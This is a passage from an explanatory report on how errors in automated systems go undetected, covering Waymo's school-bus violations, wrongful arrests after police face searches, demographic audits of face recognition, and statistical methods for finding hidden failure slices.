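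The pedestrian-injury figure is useful for judging whether replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars makes streets safer overall. Encounters with school buses make up a tiny part of the driving it covers, so it would barely change even if the cars ignored every school bus. Koopman argues that it is also weak evidence about the safety of new software. Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July 2025. At two million miles a week, its cars drove perhaps 16 million miles on the faulty release before the fix, so most of the company's record comes from versions without this fault.

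In Koopman's own comparison with human drivers, about 200 Waymo cars in Austin had collected 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, against roughly 1 per 100 human-driven cars. This overstates the difference, because a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day. NHTSA's figures suggest that each Waymo car covered 650 to 1,000 miles a week, while a typical private car covers around 250. Adjusted for distance, Waymo's rate is about three to five times the human rate. The estimate is rough, and robotaxis may also meet more school buses per mile than private cars.

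Another comparison, from the district's police, is less convincing. Assistant Chief Travis Pickford said that about 98% of drivers who got a ticket in the first semester didn't get a second one, and told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning." But by Koopman's estimate, about 99% of all human-driven cars got no ticket in that period, so most ticketed drivers would have avoided a second ticket even if the first had taught them nothing. Comparing one driver with a fleet is also odd. A ticket for one Waymo doesn't change how the others drive, but because they all run the same software, a successful update corrects every car.

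Deciding the matter requires knowing the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car fails to stop and stay stopped. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. To support Peña's claim, Waymo would also need the same share for human drivers, which the estimate of 42 million passes a year doesn't provide.

A city doesn't have to accept a known fault, even if Waymo's cars are safe on average. Koopman proposes that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside the conditions its cars could handle, and kept the cars away from them until it could prove they could handle them. This was feasible because bus routes and stop times are public, though Waymo would have lost business at busy hours.

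### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

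The two statements can both be true. Austin recorded far more violations before the fix than after it, so NHTSA must be counting many incidents that never led to a ticket in Austin. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency has kept the totals confidential. The fault was also widespread for only about two months before the fix was complete, while the query opened almost a year after it. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following year, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had dropped by three quarters.

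Waymo says the August update caused some cars to drive on after stopping or slowing for a bus, but no outside body has published a test of that explanation. NHTSA is still investigating what caused the later incidents. The ranking of the two features may not work in every situation, the software may fail to recognize some buses' signals, or remote assistants may have given more wrong answers. Each would need a different repair. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents separately. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects its final report in 2027 or early 2028, 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened.

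## Police face search: how a wrong match becomes an arrest

The Waymo car in Austin relied on a person's wrong answer, whereas in police face search people rely on software to suggest who the stranger in a photograph might be. Several people in turn then decide what to do with the suggestion. They are supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but in a number of American cases they passed a mistake along and an innocent person was jailed.

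### From a camera still to a name

A search starts with a probe image, often a still from a surveillance camera. The software finds the face in the image and usually rotates and resizes it so the eyes are in a standard position. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person. The software compares this template with the template of every face in a database, gives each comparison a similarity score, and puts the highest-scoring faces on a candidate list.

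An examiner, who may be a trained analyst or just an officer with access to the software, then looks through the list and passes on a name. A detective investigates that person, may show their photograph to a witness, and asks a judge for an arrest warrant.

Information is lost between each stage and the next. The list may contain hundreds of faces, but the detective may receive only one, and the judge knows only what the detective writes down. Robert Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from a Florida lawsuit discussed below, describes a 2015 case in Jacksonville in which an analyst sent officers a candidate's photograph and criminal history as the likely culprit, even though the software had given him a low score.

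The score is easy to misread. It measures how close two templates are, on a scale each manufacturer chooses, so a score of 93% doesn't mean there is a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person.

An operator can set a threshold, a minimum score a face must reach for the software to return it. Without one, the software ranks the whole database and returns the top of the ranking. So when the culprit isn't in the database, the software still returns a list of names, all of them wrong.

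Police have a reason to search without a score threshold. A blurred still of the culprit may score low against his own driver's license photo, so a strict threshold could leave him off the list. A long list does little harm if someone properly checks every name on it, so this design depends on the later stages.

### More faces, more false matches

A threshold reduces false matches but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose two pictures of different people pass as a match only once in a million comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, a search of a million strangers has about a 37% chance (0.999999^1,000,000) of returning no false match, and so about a 63% chance of returning at least one.

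| Faces in the database | Average false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | More than 99.99% |

Real databases can be even larger. FACES, a system that a Florida sheriff's office runs for at least 196 agencies, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to Dillon's complaint. At one false match per million images, a search would return about 38 false matches.

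False matches cluster in certain searches, which violates the assumption of independence. A man with a common sort of face may resemble dozens of people in the database, including his brothers, while a man with an unusual face resembles nobody. A blurred probe image can also resemble many faces, because it lacks the details that tell people apart. If one search in ten returned ten false matches and the rest returned none, the average would still be one per search, but only 10% of searches would return any.

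The true figure could still exceed 63%, because the average rate can also be higher than the test suggests. Testers may measure the rate on random pairs of people, whereas a local database contains many relatives and people of similar age and ancestry. The rate also differs by race and sex.

The share of matches that are correct is more useful to a detective. Suppose the culprit is in the database of a million faces in 50 of 100 searches, and the software finds him in 45 of those. At an average of one false match per search, it also returns 100 false matches, whether or not they cluster in certain searches, so only 45 of the 145 matches, or 31%, are correct.

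False matches are also hard to spot because the software chose them for looking like the culprit. The Xerox scanners' wrong digits were hard to spot for the same reason. With a larger database, the best wrong candidate tends to look even more like the culprit. A check is therefore useful only if a lookalike would probably fail it, which makes finding out where the person was that day a much better test than comparing the faces again.

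### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from other people's bank accounts in Fargo, North Dakota, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. Police in neighboring West Fargo had a similar case and asked their intelligence unit to run a face search, their chief explained in WDAY Radio's *West Fargo Police Chief clarifies involvement in Lipps case*. The search used Clearview AI, whose database contains billions of photos copied from the internet. It led to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota, and West Fargo police passed the result to Fargo's detectives.

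West Fargo police had run a face search using the photo on a fake ID. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photos of the woman using the ID (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). He pointed out that the photo on a fake ID may not show the person carrying it.

It is unclear whose face was on the card. If the card showed a picture of Lipps copied from the internet, the software made no false match, and the error arose entirely in the handoff between the two departments. West Fargo had searched for the person on the card, but Fargo took the result to identify the person in the bank. The detectives could have discovered this by asking which picture West Fargo had searched.

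The detective's own check was another comparison of faces. Lipps's public defender, Jay Greenwood, told KFGO, a Fargo radio station, that police looked at Facebook to see whether she resembled the woman in the video, and that it "kind of ended at that." PPC Land reports that the detective wrote in court documents that Lipps's facial features, body type and hairstyle appeared to match. Her lawsuit disputes this and lists differences in build, facial features and tattoos, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

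Zibolski told CNN that investigators had also taken steps "independent of AI" to identify her. It was unclear what other evidence tied her to the crimes, according to Sottile's CNN report, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. West Fargo police, who had run the search, decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

ABC News reports that Lipps spent six months in jail, while most other reports say five or a little more. The dates in a police timeline, published in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), resolve this discrepancy. The table adds the warrant date from CNN and the October 20 notice from PPC Land.

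| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since arrest |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 | A North Dakota judge signs the warrant | |
| July 14 | Officers arrest Lipps in Tennessee | 0 |
| October 20 | Tennessee tells North Dakota she is ready for transport | 98 |
| October 30 | She enters the jail in Fargo | 108 |
| December 5 | Fargo police learn that she is there | 144 |
| December 12 | They learn of her alibi | 151 |
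| December 19 | They interview her for the first time | 158 |
| December 23 | The charges are dismissed | 162 |
| December 24 | She goes free | 163 |

She was in custody for 163 days, though the face search may not account for all of them. Her own complaint says Tennessee held her while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, and Fargo police couldn't determine how much of the delay this caused. But she spent 55 days in jail in Fargo on the bank charges, unable to pay a $100,000 bond. For the first 36 of those days, the police who had sought her arrest didn't know she was in town, because the jail had no easy way to notify them.

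Lipps's bank records cleared her. Greenwood told WDAY News that while the thief was in Fargo, she was 1,200 miles away, depositing Social Security checks and buying cigarettes and a pizza. The records had existed since the spring, but Fargo police did not contact her before the arrest. A phone call might have revealed them.

On March 17, 2026, Zibolski defended his department by pointing to "a number of checks and balances" in its process. A week later he apologized for the effect on public trust, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Between the two statements, he had learned which picture West Fargo had used. His department then sent the surveillance photos to a state center trained in face search, which returned other possible suspects, though those names are also only leads.

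### A witness who confirmed the match

In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Police arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. His complaint describes each stage leading to the arrest in unusual detail, but it is one side's account and no court has tested it yet.

The complaint alleges that the probe image was a cell phone picture of a computer screen showing the surveillance video, with the man's face turned and partly in shadow. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features." According to the complaint, the sergeant didn't mention how many other candidates the software had returned, how they had scored, or how poor the picture was.

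More than two months after the incident, police then showed the restaurant's manager Dillon's photograph alongside those of five other men. She wrote that she was 100% sure Dillon was the man. Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that police denied relying on the face search alone, saying two witnesses had picked out Dillon, though the complaint describes only one.

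Even two witnesses would have added little, because a face search finds suspects who look like the culprit. An innocent suspect found through a license plate probably looks no more like the culprit than the other five men in the lineup do, so a witness who guesses will pick him about one time in six. When the suspect comes from a face search, the other men are usually a worse match for the culprit than he is, because police choose them to resemble the suspect. An honest witness with a good memory may therefore choose him even if he is innocent. According to the complaint, such a choice "merely repeats" the software's error.

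The warrant application nevertheless presented the two results as agreeing. The police already had evidence that could help tell the culprit from a lookalike. The manager had called the culprit a regular customer, which hardly fitted a man from Fort Myers. License plate readers in the county hadn't recorded either of Dillon's vehicles around the date of the crime, though this is weak evidence by itself, since he could have come in another car. Dillon had also told the detective by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose, which police could have looked for in the video. According to the complaint, the application left out all of this.

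Dillon was arrested on August 26, 2024, and spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case on October 24. The complaint says the case was dropped 69 days after the arrest, but the dates it gives are 59 days apart.

### How people judge a suggested face

Experiments indicate that examiners are a weaker safeguard than police policies assume. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications and asked them to find the person in the probe image. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists of adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained examiners did about 20 percentage points better. Dillon's complaint cites a similar average error rate for professional examiners, around 30% on simulated searches.

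These results show how hard it is to choose among lookalikes, which is a different problem from deferring to a machine. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) studied deference in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They asked volunteers to judge whether pairs of photos showed the same person, and told some of them what a computer or another person had supposedly decided. The volunteers' judgments shifted toward the earlier decision, whether it was attributed to a computer or a person. They were still as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but after seeing the word "same" they required less similarity to call a pair a match.

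That shift is especially harmful in a face search, where the wrong candidates already look very similar to the culprit. The volunteers had nothing at stake, and a detective with weeks to investigate may be more careful. But the detective may also know that the candidate has a criminal record, or have seen a score like 93%. An examiner who judged the photos before seeing the software's ranking would be less influenced by it.

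### Who enforces the rule that a match is only a lead

Police departments and vendors agree that a face search result is only a lead. Jacksonville Beach's written policy calls results "strictly investigative leads." The sheriff's office that runs FACES says they are "never 'matches'" and that officers must establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, by independent means. The Jacksonville sheriff said that if anyone offered a face search hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. Clearview prints a disclaimer on its results, according to the ACLU of Ohio, a civil liberties group.

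Treating a match as only a lead is sensible, since a wrong lead does little harm if a detective checks and drops it. But the Jacksonville Beach policy didn't define what counts as checking. Officers had to make their own "identity determination," and Dillon argues in the complaint that an officer could reasonably think a photo lineup met this requirement. Fargo had no policy on face search until March 2026 because it didn't own the software.

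Prosecutors and judges review the evidence before an arrest, as police in both cities pointed out afterward. Jacksonville Beach police said only the State Attorney's Office could decide on a warrant. Zibolski conceded in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) that his detectives had overlooked steps, but said the state's attorney's office had reviewed the case. These reviewers mostly see the detective's summary. In a Cleveland murder case described by the ACLU of Ohio, a face search returned "multiple photos of multiple people," and police asked a judge for a search warrant without disclosing that they had used face recognition. The trial judge later threw out the evidence from the warrant search, and prosecutors appealed.

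The remaining check is a lawsuit after the arrest. On November 6, 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a Florence detective who had him arrested for check fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." The department's policy already treated matches only as leads.

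The Kentucky search results alone should have raised doubts. The lawsuit alleges that the software returned two men who didn't look much alike, Osorio and the owner of a Facebook profile (Uniting Now, 2026, *Federal judge rules detective can be sued for jailing man*). At least one match had to be wrong, and the lawsuit doesn't explain why the detective chose Osorio. The judge found "good reason" to believe that a full account of that choice would have prevented the warrant.

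The ruling lets the case proceed and denies the detective immunity for now, but it doesn't decide whether he broke the law. Other courts may not follow it. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected Porcha Woodruff's suit against a Detroit detective without a trial in its *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued after a hearing in April 2025. Detroit police had arrested Woodruff in 2023 after a face search and a photo lineup.

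Detroit paid Robert Williams a $300,000 settlement over his wrongful arrest, and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that a Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay Randal Reid $200,000 for nearly a week in jail. The officers involved may face few consequences. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that the deputy involved in the wrongful arrest of a man called Nick in Jacksonville was not on a list of officers considered unreliable.

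A rule that applies before the arrest would protect people better. According to Dillon's complaint, Detroit and Indiana now prohibit arrests based only on a face search followed by a photo lineup, a combination that a lookalike can pass. Fargo's new rules ban the use of other departments' searches and require monthly reports to a commander. The ban would have stopped the Lipps case, but a monthly report could arrive after an arrest.

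### The records that exposed the errors

Bank records cleared Lipps, and Osorio showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone tried to cash the check. Jalil Richardson, whom Jacksonville police accused of stealing a car, had time sheets showing he was at work in North Carolina, according to Common Dreams. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him* reports that by then he had spent nearly three months in jail, although he has also spoken of "over 50 days." The shorter figure may cover only his time in the Jacksonville jail. Dillon's complaint doesn't state why prosecutors dropped his case.

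In the documented cases, the evidence that the match was wrong came from outside the pipeline. The accused or their lawyers had to supply it, usually after the arrest, although police could have asked for it beforehand.

Dillon's complaint now counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the US after police face searches. When Williams sued Detroit in 2021, supporters of face search called his arrest an isolated mistake, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. In more than half of the 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. The errors therefore share a known condition, which is that police checked a lookalike mainly by appearance.

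Nobody can calculate an error rate from these 15 cases, because nobody knows how many searches led to arrests or how many wrongful arrests never came to light. Lipps, Dillon, Richardson and Osorio all lived hundreds of miles from the crime, which made their innocence relatively easy to prove. A lookalike who lived near the crime and was home alone at the time would not have that evidence.

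## Audits that compare groups: what they find and what they miss

Wrongful arrests after face searches came to light one at a time, usually through evidence of where the arrested person had been. Auditors of face analysis software study many people at once, using photos for which they know the right answer. They run the photos through the software and compare its error rates between groups such as men and women. This is the standard way to find group bias, and it has found a lot of it.

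### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. In two existing collections of test photos, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people were lighter-skinned, so the researchers built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers then merged into "lighter" and "darker."

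| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people and accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Checking sex and skin type separately would have revealed only part of the problem, since Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people. The choice of test photos can also hide the gap. In one existing collection, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. If Microsoft's error rate for each group had been the same on that collection, Microsoft's overall error rate would have been about 2.2%.

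Some African parliaments had published poorer photos than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose portraits were consistent. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. This makes photo quality an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't establish that skin color caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) points out that the earlier audits hadn't investigated causes. According to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), Muthukumar later concluded that skin type has a minimal effect on gender classifiers' decisions. The errors may have come from something else that was common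 among the darker-skinned women in the test. The audit would still have exposed them, because the group it measured overlapped with the people affected by that cause.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

Labeling a face as male or female is a different task from deciding whether two photos show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), of the US standards institute NIST, complained in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that people widely cited studies like *Gender Shades* against face recognition, which those studies had not tested. To measure the same kind of effect in recognition software, the three ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, including mugshots, visa photos and pictures taken at the border.

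Algorithms failed to match two photos of the same person at rates that usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. False match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In good-quality application photos, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photos matter. Women had more false matches than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. However, some very accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches.

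Some algorithms still have large gaps between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (last updated December 2025) describes searches of about 728,000 border photos for people born in four regions. NIST sets each algorithm's score threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who aren't in the database return a false match. With one of the algorithms it highlights, no group's rate is more than three times as high. Elsewhere in the results, the rate is about 19 times as high for West African women and about 200 times as high, or 40%, for East Asian women.

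Part of that factor of 200 arises because the database contains more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, so there are more chances of a false match. Adjusting for this leaves a factor of about 60 per comparison. The adjustment is approximate because some algorithms don't compare the photo with each face separately.

Error rates can differ even more between narrower groups. One algorithm mistakes two Nigerian women over 65 for the same person about once in 72 comparisons, and two Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* tracks 50 such groups, formed from five regions, five age ranges and two sexes.

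### The British police database

British police use software from the German company Cognitec to search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photos. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested this software and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the government published in December 2025. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and a test database of about 180,000 real custody photos, balanced by sex and ethnicity. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914.

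With no score threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. An auditor who ran only this test would have found no meaningful difference between groups. The bias appeared in searches for people who weren't in the database. The table gives the share of those searches that returned at least one false match, and the share of searches for people in the database that found them.

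| Threshold | Person found | False match, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so here too the problem was much worse for one combination of race and sex than for either alone. False matches harm people in the database, who may become suspects because they resemble someone else, usually of their own group. At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the software then missed 13% of Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 9% of white and 2% of Asian volunteers.

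The government plans to replace the Cognitec software with an algorithm from the French company Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a separate test concludes that this algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation. There may be no gap between groups, or the test may have been too small to confirm one. The National Physical Laboratory counts software as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, a standard that is easier to meet in a smaller test.

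### Why the gaps were visible

Each of these audits began with a list of groups and a label for every person in the test. Without the labels, the errors on darker-skinned women would have been scattered through the 1,270 portraits, and someone would have had to notice what the misclassified people had in common.

The errors were also frequent enough to compare between groups. Microsoft's program misclassified about 56 of 271 darker-skinned women, far too many to be due to chance. In the British test, the laboratory analyzed the gap in false matches at a threshold of 0.80, where about 100 searches returned a false match. At 0.85, the published rates imply only about nine. About seven of those came from searches for Black women, who made up 15% of the volunteers, but the laboratory considered the differences too small to be statistically significant.

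Finally, a gap between groups is evidence of a problem even if nobody has decided in advance what error rate is acceptable for labeling portraits. The program's results on lighter-skinned men show how accurate it can be with this kind of photo, so an error rate of 20.8% for another group needs an explanation. Auditors have no such comparison when errors don't follow a named group.

### Rare conditions disappear in the average

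Suppose a program is wrong on 1% of ordinary photos but on 40% of photos that meet some unknown condition, and the condition occurs in 0.5% of photos. A test of 10,000 photos would, on average, turn out like this:

| Photos | Number | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Without it | 9,950 | 1% | 99.5 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.2% | 119.5 |

The overall error rate rises only from 1% to about 1.2%, and auditors who didn't expect exactly 1% would see nothing odd. If the condition is equally common among men and women, both have the same 1.2% error rate. Even if it were twice as common among women, their rate would be only 1.4%, and auditors would need about 53,000 people of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they knew the condition, 50 photos that met it would be more than enough to reveal the failure.

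About the same share of people have an identical twin. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, puts it at 0.7% in the US and 0.5% in West Africa, and lists twins among the remaining difficulties for face search. The British volunteers included one pair. The software never confused them, but their similarity scores were in the range typical of two photos of one person. The laboratory left comparisons between them out of its results. This was a reasonable way to keep one pair from distorting the averages, but those averages therefore don't show how well the software tells twins apart.

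Image size is another example. Grother shows that shrinking a face to 32 by 24 pixels can produce high similarity scores between different people. The eyes in the British test photos were about 200 pixels apart, so the test included no tiny faces. Even if it had, a comparison of ethnic groups would miss the problem if tiny faces caused false matches in every group.

### What zero errors can show

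A test with no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is found by solving

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a test finds no errors, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3 divided by the number of trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Microsoft's program made no errors on lighter-skinned South African women, but the test included only about 27 of them, so its true error rate for that group could have been as high as 11%.

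For the 3,914 British searches without a false match at 0.90, the limit is 3 ÷ 3,914, or about 0.08%. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports an estimated 25,000 real searches a month, so up to 19 a month could produce a false match without contradicting the test. This limit is too low because the 3,914 searches came from only 401 people, and several photos of one face aren't independent trials. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test database. If the chance of a false match grew in proportion, as it does with many search algorithms but not all, the limit would rise to about 8%.

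By the same rule, auditors need about 300 error-free inputs from a hidden slice to show that its error rate is below 1%. If the slice makes up 0.5% of all inputs and nobody knows how to pick it out, they would have to test about 60,000 random inputs to include 300 from it.

### Auditing thousands of groups at once

Auditors could respond by naming many more groups. CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos, describes each face with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person is smiling or wearing glasses. There are 9,880 ways to choose three of the 40, and each choice allows eight combinations of yes and no:

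9,880 × 8 = 79,040

If auditors tested each combination at the usual 5% significance level, they would get about 3,950 false alarms even if the program treated every combination alike. A stricter level reduces false alarms but, as the National Physical Laboratory notes, also makes real differences easier to miss. Many combinations would contain only a few photos.

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) offer a better method. They were worried about programs that look fair on each attribute but not on combinations. Suppose a program makes all its errors on Black men and white women, and the four combinations of race and sex are equally common. Men, women, Black people and white people then all have the same error rate. Kearns and colleagues therefore set a limit that must hold for every group in a large family, such as all groups that a certain kind of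 formula can pick out from the recorded attributes:

share of the group × difference between its error rate and the overall rate ≤ γ

Here γ is a small tolerance that the auditor chooses. The auditor marks which test inputs the program got wrong and trains a second program to predict those errors from the attributes, which avoids checking the groups one by one. If the second program finds a group that breaks the limit, the developers retrain the original program with a penalty for that group, and the auditor searches again. Kearns and colleagues prove that the search can be extremely slow in the worst case, but ordinary learning algorithms did well in their experiments.

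*Multicalibration*, by Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), describes a related guarantee for programs that output probabilities. Within every group in the family that isn't too small, when the program gives people a 70% chance of something, it should happen to about 70% of them. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. By that measure, going from four groups to 79,040 multiplies the data needed by about eight, not by 20,000.

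This approach makes it practical to check thousands of combinations, but it helps less with small groups. For the condition in the earlier example, the share is 0.5% and the difference is 38.8 percentage points, so their product is about 0.2%. An auditor who set γ at 0.5% would pass the program even though it fails on 40% of these photos. Halving γ makes the audit stricter but roughly quadruples the data it needs.

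The guarantee also covers only groups that the recorded attributes can describe. No combination of smiles, glasses and beards identifies people who have a twin. Auditors could let the second program use the photo itself, which would make the audit similar to algorithms that look for unnamed slices. Using the photo might reveal a problem with tiny faces, but a photo doesn't show whether the person's twin is in the database.

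### Measuring errors that belong to one person

Some errors may have no condition in common. One source of such errors is chance in the training data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured its effect in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* for programs that make yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether someone will commit another crime. They trained many models, each on a random sample of the training data that allowed repeats, and counted how often the prediction for each person flipped.

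Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of the models agree about a person. If *B* models give *B*₀ answers of no and *B*₁ answers of yes, it is

1 − (2 × *B*₀ × *B*₁) ÷ (*B* × (*B* − 1))

Suppose 101 models split 50 to 51 on someone. Self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree, is then 0.495, so the person's result is no better than a coin toss. With a split of 11 to 90, it is 0.80. Cooper and colleagues found that the answer was effectively arbitrary for some people, and they propose that a system should decline to decide in such cases. They also found that the apparent unfairness between groups on standard test data was mostly small once they accounted for this randomness.

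The method needs neither group labels nor correct answers, which makes it unusually useful for finding isolated errors. But it measures instability, so it can miss a person whom the model gets wrong every time. Only one of Kriesel's two Xerox machines would have looked unstable, the one whose mistakes varied between runs. The method also requires the training data and the means to train many models, which a police force that buys its software doesn't have.

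Comparing different systems makes stable errors easier to find. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial services that analyze text, images and speech. It found more inputs that every available service got wrong than independent errors would produce. When one service improved, it mostly improved on inputs that another service already got right.

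The error rates in *Gender Shades* show how to interpret such overlaps. If the three programs' errors were independent, all three would misclassify about one of the 1,270 people. Using each group's own error rates raises the expected number to about seven, nearly all of them darker-skinned women. A count of seven would therefore be no sign of a further problem, but a count of 30 would mean that something besides their group makes some people hard for all three programs to classify. Unlike counting flips, this method requires knowing each person's correct label.

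The British test results hint at such personal errors. At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory gives the rate for Black women as 9.9%, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. If each volunteer contributed a similar number of searches, there were nearly 600 for Black women, and independent searches would have given a standard error of about 1.2 points. The larger reported standard error suggests that the false matches were concentrated on certain women, while others had few or none. The group's average would then be too low for the first set of women and too high for the others.

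### Are these errors harder to detect than group bias?

For auditors who test a random sample, errors from a rare condition are usually harder to spot than a gap between named groups. Microsoft's gap was obvious with 1,270 portraits, but in a test of 10,000 photos, the 20 errors from the rare condition would be mixed in with about 100 others. Even auditors who noticed the extra errors would have no named group to guide their search.

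A single output can prove an error if someone can check it. Kriesel needed only one page to prove that a scanner had changed a number, and an alibi can prove that police have the wrong person. But a single false match can't prove group bias. A Black woman whom the software wrongly matches can show that it made a mistake, but she can't tell from her own case whether it makes that mistake more often with Black women.

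Group bias is also hard to detect when nobody has recorded the groups. NIST has no detailed ethnicity data for its international photos, so it uses country of birth as a proxy and selects countries with little recent migration from other continents. A company that keeps no such information about the people in its photos can't calculate a gap between groups, so its auditors can't see even a very large bias.

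The British test used a version of Cognitec's software released in 2020, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that several newer versions have followed. A bias can also be found without the right people hearing about it. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for more than a year before the test results came out. Police forces had successfully opposed a measure to counter it, complaining that the more accurate setup produced fewer potential suspects. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of the UK's data protection regulator said her office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the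 police.

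## Chest X-ray classifiers: searching for failures nobody listed

When a medical image classifier makes errors under a condition nobody recorded, that condition is often the absence of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. A network trained on chest X-rays may learn to recognize which hospital took the picture, or whether doctors have already treated the patient, because both are correlated with the diagnosis. Its test scores then look excellent because the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures.

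### A classifier that recognized the hospital

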